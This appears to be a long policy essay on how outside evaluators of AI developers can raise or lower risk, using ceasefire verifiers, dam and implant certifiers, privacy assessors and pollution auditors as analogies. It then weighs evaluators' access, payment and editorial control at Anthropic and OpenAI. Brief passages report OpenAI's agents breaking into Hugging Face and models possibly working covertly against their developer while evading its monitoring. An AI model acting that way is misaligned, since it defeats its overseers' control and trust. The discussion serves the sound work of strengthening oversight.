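Kosovo also had unarmed observers. By the autumn of 1998, Serbian forces had driven many Albanians from their homes into the mountains. The American negotiator Richard Holbrooke warned Milošević that NATO would bomb Yugoslavia unless he ceased fire and withdrew troops so that the Albanians could return before winter. Milošević agreed in October. The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe then sent the Kosovo Verification Mission, headed by the American diplomat William Walker, to check whether the ceasefire was holding.

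The agreement allowed the mission up to 2,000 unarmed verifiers. They could travel through the province, visit the sites of clashes, talk to commanders on both sides and report what they found, but they could not arrest anyone, separate the combatants or protect a village under attack.

At first the Serbian side largely complied. The KLA used the pause to retake territory and resume its attacks, and Milošević then resumed the campaign against it. Kuperman cites confidential minutes in which NATO's governing council called the KLA the main initiator of the violence. He also quotes the German general Klaus Naumann, then chairman of NATO's military committee, who recalled Walker telling the council that the KLA had committed most of the violations.

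An adverse report on Serbian forces for breaking the ceasefire could lead to bombing. The KLA had not signed Holbrooke's agreement, and no one was threatening to bomb it. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the report cost was very high for the Serbian side and close to zero for the KLA. The KLA could also gain from an adverse report on Serbian forces, so it had reason to provoke them into conduct that the verifiers would report.

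In January 1999, verifiers found about 45 Albanians dead in the village of Račak after a Serbian operation. Walker told reporters that Serbian forces had massacred civilians. Belgrade said the dead were rebels killed in combat. The deaths increased the pressure on Western governments to act, and in February they convened peace talks at Rambouillet in France. The Albanian delegation signed the proposed agreement, which according to Kuperman promised a referendum on independence, but Belgrade refused to sign.

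The verifiers left Kosovo on March 20, 1999, and NATO began bombing four days later. By Kuperman's figures, Serbian forces then expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed an estimated 10,000 people. Belgrade gave in after eleven weeks. The refugees returned, and Albanians drove out more than 100,000 Serbs.

People still dispute who broke the ceasefire, partly because a count of violations treats an ambush on a police car and an attack on a village as equal. The KLA could have committed most of the violations while Serbian forces did most of the killing. People also still argue over the deaths at Račak. Nobody can say with confidence whether the verifiers raised or lowered the number of deaths, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Kuperman's evidence is mostly about the threat of bombing and the ceasefire, both of which came before the verifiers. The expulsions accelerated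 after the verifiers left, but they left so close to the start of the bombing that the two effects cannot be separated.

By Naumann's account, the mission knew who was breaking the ceasefire and told NATO, but the KLA still had no reason to stop. Something similar could happen if only one of two competing AI developers faced consequences for what its evaluator found. That developer might slow down, as Serbian forces did in October, and its rival could use the time to catch up.

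### Rescue, false protection and haste

Evidence from wars points to three ways observers can raise risk. Their presence can amount to a promise of rescue, people can mistake it for protection, or the prospect of observers can provoke one side to act before they arrive.

The KLA took risks because it hoped to be rescued, and it had reason to hope because NATO backed the verifiers. AI auditing has no close equivalent. METR cannot pay a developer's damages, repair its model or defeat its competitors. Some rebels provoked massacres to draw in a foreign air force, but a company would not cause an accident to attract an audit. A developer might hope that a government would save it after a disaster because the country had come to depend on its models, but it could hope for that with or without an evaluator.

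Srebrenica, in Bosnia, is the worst example of false protection. The UN had declared the town a safe area and stationed Dutch troops there. In 1995, Serb forces took some of the peacekeepers hostage and killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks. The peacekeepers were lightly armed, so unarmed observers would have had even less chance of stopping the attack. Blocq recounts that a UN report in 2000 acknowledged that when a mission arrives, people expect it to protect them, whatever its orders. Civilians who expect protection may stay in a village they would otherwise have fled. The statistical studies did not measure how often that happened, so it is only a possible explanation for the deaths associated with observers.

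Observers can also appear to know more than they do. Blocq describes fieldwork in which Séverine Autesserre found that peacekeepers moved from one country to the next and often lived apart from local people, so they never understood the conflicts around them. Someone who sees peacekeepers' vehicles every day may assume the peacekeepers would notice an attack being planned.

AI companies face the same danger. An engineer who would have asked for another week of tests on biological weapons may not ask because SecureBio is going to test the model, without knowing that SecureBio will have only four days. Customers and officials may also overestimate the testing when they read that outside experts have evaluated a model. Villagers in a war are seldom told what observers will not cover, and may have nowhere to go if they are. An evaluator can reduce the danger by telling the developer's staff exactly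 what it will not examine before they plan their own tests.

Observers can also hasten attacks before they arrive, since an army that expects a monitored ceasefire has reason to seize territory before it starts. Kuperman notes that governments facing intervention sometimes hold back to avoid triggering it, but at other times intensify their attacks to defeat a rebellion before outsiders can act. The prospect of an observer can therefore reduce violence or bring it forward, depending partly on whether a quick victory is possible.

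A developer could respond to a planned audit in the same way. If it knows that an evaluator will start work in June, it can release a model in May or complete a risky training run before the evaluator has access. Even a developer that understands the evaluator's role could do this, because it only needs to know the date. Starting without notice would prevent this but is hardly practical, since the evaluator needs a desk and a security pass. The evaluator could instead insist on seeing records from the months before it arrived. The developer would still keep the customers it won by releasing early, as the army keeps the hill, but it could no longer count on hiding how little testing it had done.

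## When a clean report becomes a shield

If an outside evaluator such as SecureBio finds nothing seriously wrong with a model, the developer can cite the result to other people. After an accident, a judge may blame the developer less because of it. A hospital considering buying the model may ask fewer questions, and an engineer who wants another week of tests may drop the request.

Only the judge's leniency creates moral hazard in the strict sense, because it shifts part of the loss to someone else. The hospital and the engineer have misjudged how much the evaluation covered, and a clearer report could correct them. But it would not change the behavior of a developer that already understood the report and was counting on it for leniency in court.

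In the earlier illustration, a clean report removed half of the developer's loss from an accident, and the weakest auditor made some developers less careful. With the same detection rate and report cost, this happens only if a clean report removes more than a sixth of the loss. If it removed a tenth, the auditor would slightly raise the highest cost of care a developer will accept, from 80 to 84. The auditor's effect therefore depends heavily on how much protection a certificate gives, and disasters at certified companies give some idea of that.

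### The dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a tailings dam, which holds wet mining waste, collapsed at Vale's iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

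TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the dam's safety factor, which is the strength holding a dam together divided by the forces pushing it apart. At 1.0 the two are equal. For liquefaction, when waterlogged mud stops behaving like a solid and begins to flow, they got 1.09. The *Relatório Final* of the Controladoria-Geral da União, Brazil's federal anti-corruption office, notes that rules and good practice set minimums from 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the conditions. An engineer at another firm told police that his counterpart at TÜV SÜD had admitted using a minimum of 1.05 because otherwise the dam would not pass.

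TÜV SÜD disputes that account. It says the Brazilian standard left the minimum safety factor for liquefaction to the auditor's judgement, which the Controladoria accepts. It also says its assumptions were stricter than those of earlier auditors, whose method would have given a safety factor above 1.3. The Controladoria agrees, but replies that such a low result should have made the engineers more cautious.

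TÜV SÜD had more power than an AI evaluator. The owner of a mining dam had to send the National Mining Agency a stability declaration twice a year. A negative declaration would have closed the dam at once, and TÜV SÜD could have halted the dam's use and triggered an emergency plan by refusing to sign. WirtschaftsWoche's *Gericht entzieht Tüv Süd die Erlaubnis zur Zertifizierung von Dämmen* reported that the engineer who signed later said Vale had pressed for a positive result.

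TÜV SÜD gave Vale 17 safety recommendations along with the clean declaration, but had no power to enforce them. It says Vale failed to carry out many of them. The Controladoria-Geral da União's *Nota Técnica Nº 2449/2024* (2024) argues that TÜV SÜD should have refused to sign until Vale had acted, because an owner that already holds a positive declaration can easily ignore the advice that came with it. This is the clearest sign in the case that a clean report made Vale less careful. An AI evaluator could avoid this mistake by withholding its favourable conclusion until the developer has made the changes it asked for.

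The declaration probably also made the regulator less vigilant. The Mining Agency ranked dams for inspection partly by these declarations, so a false one made an inspection less likely. In June 2018, an incident had occurred while workers were installing drains in the dam. Vale and TÜV SÜD kept the incident from the agency, which later said it deserved the highest severity rating.

TÜV SÜD replies that the authorities kept checking the dam anyway. The company told Estado de Minas for *Brumadinho* (2026) that state prosecutors opened an inquiry in October 2018 and that an official inspection in November found no safety problems. The Controladoria's lawyers answer that the Mining Agency might have found what other inspectors missed. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the inspection is evidence against the idea that a certificate makes officials stop checking altogether.

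Investors relied on Vale's safety claims too. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that Vale had misled investors about its dams while raising more than $1 billion in American debt markets. Vale settled the case for $55.9 million in March 2023, according to NYU Law's *SEC v. Vale S.A.*

### Who paid for the collapse

Vale tried to pass some of the blame to its certifier. In May 2019, WirtschaftsWoche reported that Vale was suing TÜV SÜD for breach of contract, arguing that the certificate it had paid for was faulty. That month a Brazilian court barred TÜV SÜD from certifying dams and froze about €13 million of its assets. Der Spiegel's *Brasilianische Richterin wirft TÜV Süd Versagen vor* quotes the judge calling the dam's collapse "not unforeseeable", since people at both companies had discussed the danger more than a year before.

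The certificate did not save Vale much money. In 2021 Vale agreed with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors to pay about R$37.7 billion. The following year the Controladoria fined it R$86.3 million, as its *Nota Técnica 2894/2022* (2022) records. In 2023 the Controladoria fined TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary R$18,210.51, and the subsidiary appealed. The gap between the fines is weak evidence of who was more at fault, because the law ties them to each company's revenue. The Controladoria also punished TÜV SÜD only for misleading the Mining Agency, and expressly declined to decide whether the declarations had contributed to the collapse.

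A court in Munich is considering that question. Relatives, survivors and two municipalities are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD, which denies liability and says the dam was stable when its subsidiary certified it. In December 2026 the judges began questioning engineers about what the company had known. The claimants' lawyers say Brazilian staff raised their doubts with a German engineer before the company decided to certify the dam, according to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. A Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague. The court is not expected to rule before 2027.

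If TÜV SÜD had to pay the whole €600 million and Vale's bill fell by the same amount, the certificate would still have covered less than a tenth of Vale's 2021 settlement. That is below the one-sixth at which the weakest auditor in the illustration begins to do harm. But Vale's managers made their decisions in 2018, when they could not know how little protection the certificate would give. They may also have wanted to protect themselves, since a manager who fears prison can value a certificate far more than the company does. The certificate may yet help some of them, as criminal proceedings against employees of both companies opened in Brazil only in early 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026).

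### The implants with a valid certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP held a valid certificate from its notified body, an organisation that European governments authorise to check medical device makers. That body was TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD.

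PIP's auditors mostly saw documents. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP gave it design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that all described the approved gel, and systematically hid everything about the unapproved one. It also says its job was to check the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. It could suspend the certificates, and did so in March 2010, after the fraud came to light.

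Comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold might have exposed the company much earlier, because the two bore no relation to each other. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), France's highest court held in 2018 that the auditors should have investigated further, because they had said they were checking PIP's records of raw materials. An AI evaluator could similarly check that the model on sale is the one it tested.

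The courts have struggled to decide how much TÜV Rheinland should have done. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must act if they see evidence that a device may not comply. It left the conditions for liability to national law, and Taylor Wessing (2017) suggested this might create more uncertainty than it removed.

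That is roughly what happened in France. A commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women, but an appeal court then cleared the company. Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reported that France's highest court overturned that ruling in October 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court rejected many of the claims, including those of all women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). Other appeal courts reached very different conclusions that year. In May 2023 the highest court overturned all or part of those judgments and sent the dispute to Lyon. The criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of their victims.

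The certificate therefore gave PIP's managers no protection in court, and there is no sign that they expected any. They wanted it because they could not sell implants in Europe without it. The danger was that surgeons and distributors had little reason to suspect a certified product, so the fraud could go on for years. The women sued the certifier because PIP had collapsed, which suggests that a certificate may do more to give victims someone else to sue than to protect the company that holds it.

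A company can also cite a clean result as if it covered things that nobody checked. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Clearview advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, as measured by a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of legal action in California, Illinois and Europe.

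### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about who could see their information. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to hire an outside assessor to examine it every two years for twenty years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, could report to the FTC but could not order Facebook to change anything. This makes the case more like AI evaluation than cases involving a dam or an implant, which legally needed a certificate.

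PwC concluded in its report for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. In 2014, a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, had used a personality quiz to collect data on the people who took it and on their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. It had learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, less than halfway through the period PwC assessed, yet PwC indicated no problem in its conclusion.

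An assessor can confirm that a company has rules for outside app developers, and staff to apply them, without learning that one developer has given its data away. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018) that these reviews relied too heavily on what a company's managers said about their own controls. The FTC seems to have agreed, since its 2019 order required Facebook's assessor to do its own sampling and testing rather than rely primarily on management's word.

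The clean assessments did not protect Facebook from punishment either. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The assessments may have delayed the FTC's investigation, which it announced only after the transfer became a public scandal in March 2018. But the agency had few privacy staff and many companies to watch, so it might have missed the transfer even if there had been no assessor.

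### Whether staff feel covered

These cases provide little evidence about engineers who drop requests for more tests. That evidence has to come from experiments and research on organisations, most of which was not about audits.

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), tested advisers with a conflict of interest. People guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. When advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did.

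The guessers discounted the biased advice, but not enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to $18 once they knew about the conflict, so the disclosure meant to protect them left them worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned, or because they expected the guessers to discount the advice and raised it to compensate.

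The experiment could not fully separate advisers' feeling that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned from tactical exaggeration. Only that feeling resembles the way an engineer might feel protected by a report. The advisers and guessers were also strangers who would never meet again. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest tended to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. An AI developer can usually choose whether to fix a fault before an evaluator describes it, so disclosure may work better there than it did in the coin-jar experiment.

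An argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan fits a developer's staff more closely. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why more guards might not make nuclear sites safer. Any new guard could be a thief. Guards may leave the work to one another. And managers who trust the extra protection may run risks they would otherwise avoid.

Suppose one tester misses 20 per cent of serious faults. Two testers who work just as hard, and independently of each other, together miss only 4 per cent. If each relaxes because the other is there, and misses half the faults, together they miss 25 per cent, which is worse than one tester alone. Even if each relaxes less and misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, so most of the benefit of adding a second tester is lost.

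Sagan shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. Hospitals should be a good place to find out, since many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little good evidence to say whether the second check reduces errors. If it reliably made errors much rarer or much more common, the studies would probably have shown it.

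A clean report might also make people careless through moral licensing, psychologists' theory that people who have just done something good feel freer to do something bad. Mazar and Zhong (2010) reported in *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?* that students who had shopped in an online store full of environmentally friendly products were then more likely to cheat and steal than students who had shopped in an ordinary one.

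This research has not held up well. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová, 2019) reports three failed attempts to reproduce the cheating result. Blanken and colleagues (2015) reviewed 91 licensing studies and found a modest average effect, about a third of a standard deviation. When Kuper and Bott (2019) adjusted those results for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the effect shrank to between zero and about half that size.

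Even a robust licensing effect would be weak evidence about auditing, because passing an evaluation isn't a good deed. Sagan's explanation requires only that busy people leave a job to someone else who appears to be doing it. A developer could easily test for this by planting known faults in a model and seeing whether its own testers find fewer when they know an outside evaluation will follow.

### Certificates that came with improvement

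Brumadinho and PIP are famous because they went badly wrong. Certified dams that hold get little attention, so a list of disasters makes certificates look worse than they are. Suppose a country has 900 certified dams, of which 2 in 1,000 fail each decade, and 100 uncertified dams, of which 10 in 1,000 fail. It can expect 1.8 failures per decade among the certified dams and 1 among the uncertified ones. Certified dams would account for most of the failures even though each one is one-fifth as likely to fail.

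The same bias can hide certificates that were wrong but did no harm. Der Spiegel reported that TÜV SÜD warned the Brazilian authorities in March 2019 about eight more of Vale's dams, all of which were still standing two months later. If the Brumadinho dam had held, perhaps nobody outside the two companies would have asked how it received a clean declaration with a safety factor of 1.09.

Studies of ordinary certified companies are more encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a common quality management standard. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, but total injury costs did not. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that American factories certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, complied better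 with air pollution rules. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found about a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses after workplaces were certified under a safety standard. It also found that workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification.

Matching companies on size, industry and past record does not fully remove this selection problem, because researchers cannot match them on how much their managers care about safety. Employers also bear much of the cost when their own workers are hurt, so they have more reason to be careful than an AI developer whose model harms strangers.

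These studies also cannot isolate the effect of protection from blame. Certification brings advice, new procedures, repeat visits and sometimes new customers, all of which could improve safety, so safety could improve overall even if protection from blame reduces it.

A fair comparison would take a large group of similar companies and randomly choose which ones to audit. It would then randomly choose which of the audited companies could use a clean report in their defence after an accident. Someone other than the auditor would measure how careful each company was, for example by counting the tests it ran. Comparing the two audited groups would show how the possibility of using the report as a defence affected care, and comparing them with the unaudited companies would show whether auditing made companies more careful overall.

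No such study appears to exist, for AI or for any other industry. The closest substitute may be research on doctors who could not be sued. For decades, American service members on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, while their families, who used the same hospitals, could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference to show that immunity reduced the intensity of hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. The doctors seem to have cut mostly care that patients could do without. An AI developer would have no patient in front of it to make it hesitate, and under pressure to release a model it might cut something more important.

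## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An auditor that cannot stop a release usually cannot make the developer give it access to models and staff either. It needs the developer's permission for that access and for publishing what it learned from confidential material, and the developer often pays its fee. Because outside evaluation of AI is mostly voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's work can choose another one next time.

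The auditor's access limits how many faults it can find. The fee can affect how many of them it reports, because an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Permission to publish determines how much of the findings reaches the people who could act on them.

In the earlier illustration, an auditor that catches haste 60 per cent of the time raises the threshold for care from 80 to 100, if the developer loses 50 from an adverse report. If the developer shows the auditor only half of the relevant material, detection falls to 30 per cent and the threshold to 70, which is worse than having no auditor. If the auditor also doesn't report one finding in three, the threshold falls to 60. If redactions then make the report so vague that the developer loses only 20 from it, the threshold falls to 54.

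### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent the results to the state regulator.

Auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

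In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the regulator to test a different system. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

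The researchers also sent the re-checkers to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checkers found 59 per cent of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

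The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the same firms behaving differently, not from better firms replacing worse ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the comparison plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely high readings at the comparison plants enlarge the estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of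 violations.

Only the dirtiest plants responded because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Even honest auditors had no power over the plants, so they made a difference where the regulator was likely to punish what they reported.

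The experiment cannot show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. But the rules probably depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and invented the readings as before. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients if auditors had not been assigned at random.

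### Who pays, and who comes back

Factories that supply foreign brands undergo similar audits, in which a private firm checks for child labour, excessive hours, blocked fire exits and other breaches of the brand's code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, all carried out by one large auditing company, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The study compared each factory's audits with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

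Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 per cent fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams reported more. Teams that included women reported 6 or 7 per cent more than all-male teams. This may be partly because most factory workers were women and, according to interviews with auditors, spoke more openly to other women. Auditors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

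These effects are small compared with the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Unlike a plant in Gujarat, a factory that paid for its audit could not easily look for a more lenient auditor. If that is the reason, letting the audited party choose its auditor does more damage than letting it pay. The comparison is rough because the industries differ and Short and colleagues had no re-checks to show how many violations the auditors missed.

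The result for returning auditors suggests that repeat visits, which encourage an AI developer to change its habits, may also make the evaluator more forgiving. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors. An AI evaluator could rotate its staff too, although each new person would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, which summarises a wider review by Short and Toffel, reports that monitors are more lenient when they can sell other services to the company they monitor and when they face more competition from other monitors. The customer may want a clean report, so competing to please it can make monitors less strict, even though competition normally improves a service.

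Independence alone doesn't make an auditor good, however. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. But the brand was inspecting its suppliers, not itself, so this doesn't mean that an AI developer's internal testers are better than outsiders. A closer parallel would be a hospital chain or a government that used its own staff to test the models it buys.

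### Anthropic's business partner

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

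Anthropic therefore chose the evaluator, pays it and does other business with it. In factory audits, similar arrangements were associated with milder reports. This is a reason to check Faculty's work closely, but not evidence that Faculty has been lenient. A large consulting firm may have more to lose from a scandal, and more income from other sources, than a small evaluator that depends on one developer.

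In a September 2026 open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They also asked for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Other evaluators have commercial interests too. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the organisation as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and advertises a product for monitoring AI agents. An evaluator that sells safety tools could be tempted to judge a likely buyer leniently or to exaggerate the danger its tool addresses. Goodfire reportedly turned down an OpenAI offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which thezvi takes as a sign of its motives. The refusal suggests that Goodfire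 values its independence, but it still has a commercial relationship to protect.

### Evaluators without a fee

METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofit evaluators would use their own money. Without a fee, payment is no longer a source of pressure, but the evaluator still needs the developer to give it access.

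METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, have acknowledged this pressure. In the summer of 2026 they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI removed confidential information from their report, and the two nonprofits changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

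They had a respectable reason, since a harsher report might have meant no investigation next time. But election monitors who keep quiet about problems to prevent violence also have a respectable reason.

Access also determined how much the two groups could find out. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They still praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

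### Who has the last word

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in its talks with some evaluators.

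Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

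Anthropic distinguishes between old and new evaluators. If it counts Faculty as new, it would both pay Faculty and have the right to approve its reports. In October, the two companies were still working out how Faculty would report.

A company's right to approve a report can affect what the report says even if the company never objects, because an evaluator that expects an objection may leave a passage out of the first draft. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. The disclosure helps readers judge the report, but they can't learn from it what, if anything, the evaluator chose to leave out.

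### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they publish, but the agreements differ in other ways.

| Assessor | Length and subject | Contact with staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models work covertly against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before any substantive talk with others | Two reports |
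| METR | A first phase on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second, broader assessment still depends on agreement about its scope | Not in OpenAI's published list of access | Findings from the assessment |
| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 | Pre-approved researchers | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
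| Goodfire | Work inside OpenAI on what happens within models during training | Works closely with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

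These terms protect the conclusion better than the evidence for it. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitoring would miss a certain kind of deception, but has to remove the example that proves it. OpenAI's own engineers could still fix the problem, but a regulator or court would have a serious claim it could not check. The report would therefore harm OpenAI much less than the full version would.

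The rules on staff contact are likely to reduce what assessors find. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An engineer who knows that a test was rushed can tell an assessor where to look. If OpenAI has to be brought in first, the engineer may decide not to talk. Von Arx also points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where staff may discuss such problems before anyone writes a formal report.

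### The gap between the promise and the terms

Two months after Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", the assessors had a limited range of subjects, limited time and mostly limited contact with staff. In October, METR had published a proposal for a broad survey of how a developer's AI systems misbehave. It suggested that evaluators should ideally be able to use the company's code and computing systems much as an employee studying the same questions would. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment it had agreed with METR was narrower than that proposal.

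Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the assessors investigate. Very few audits would meet that standard, because an auditor and a company normally have to agree on some limits. The more serious problem is that OpenAI set the limits after choosing the assessors, with no outside rule about what it had to include.

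The agreements still improve on what outside testers had before. According to ITPro, assessors may get access to material such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This access lets them investigate why a model misbehaves, which is hard to do with only the finished model. At least for Apollo, the November terms also give OpenAI less control over publication than its 2025 contracts did.

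### Why the companies want limits

AI companies would have reasons for caution even if they had nothing to hide. The people who spoke to Reuters said the companies fear that evaluators' staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. Evaluators work for several developers, and Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major ones in 2025. Someone who has seen how OpenAI trains its models could be working with Anthropic a month later and accidentally reveal a trade secret.

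Two proposed changes would make leaks less likely. One is to have the company's employees watch the evaluators at work, but staff may say less with a colleague watching. The other is to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. There are few qualified evaluators, so this could leave other developers without one. The restriction would also make it harder to compare developers, as METR did when it examined the internal models of four companies in early 2026.

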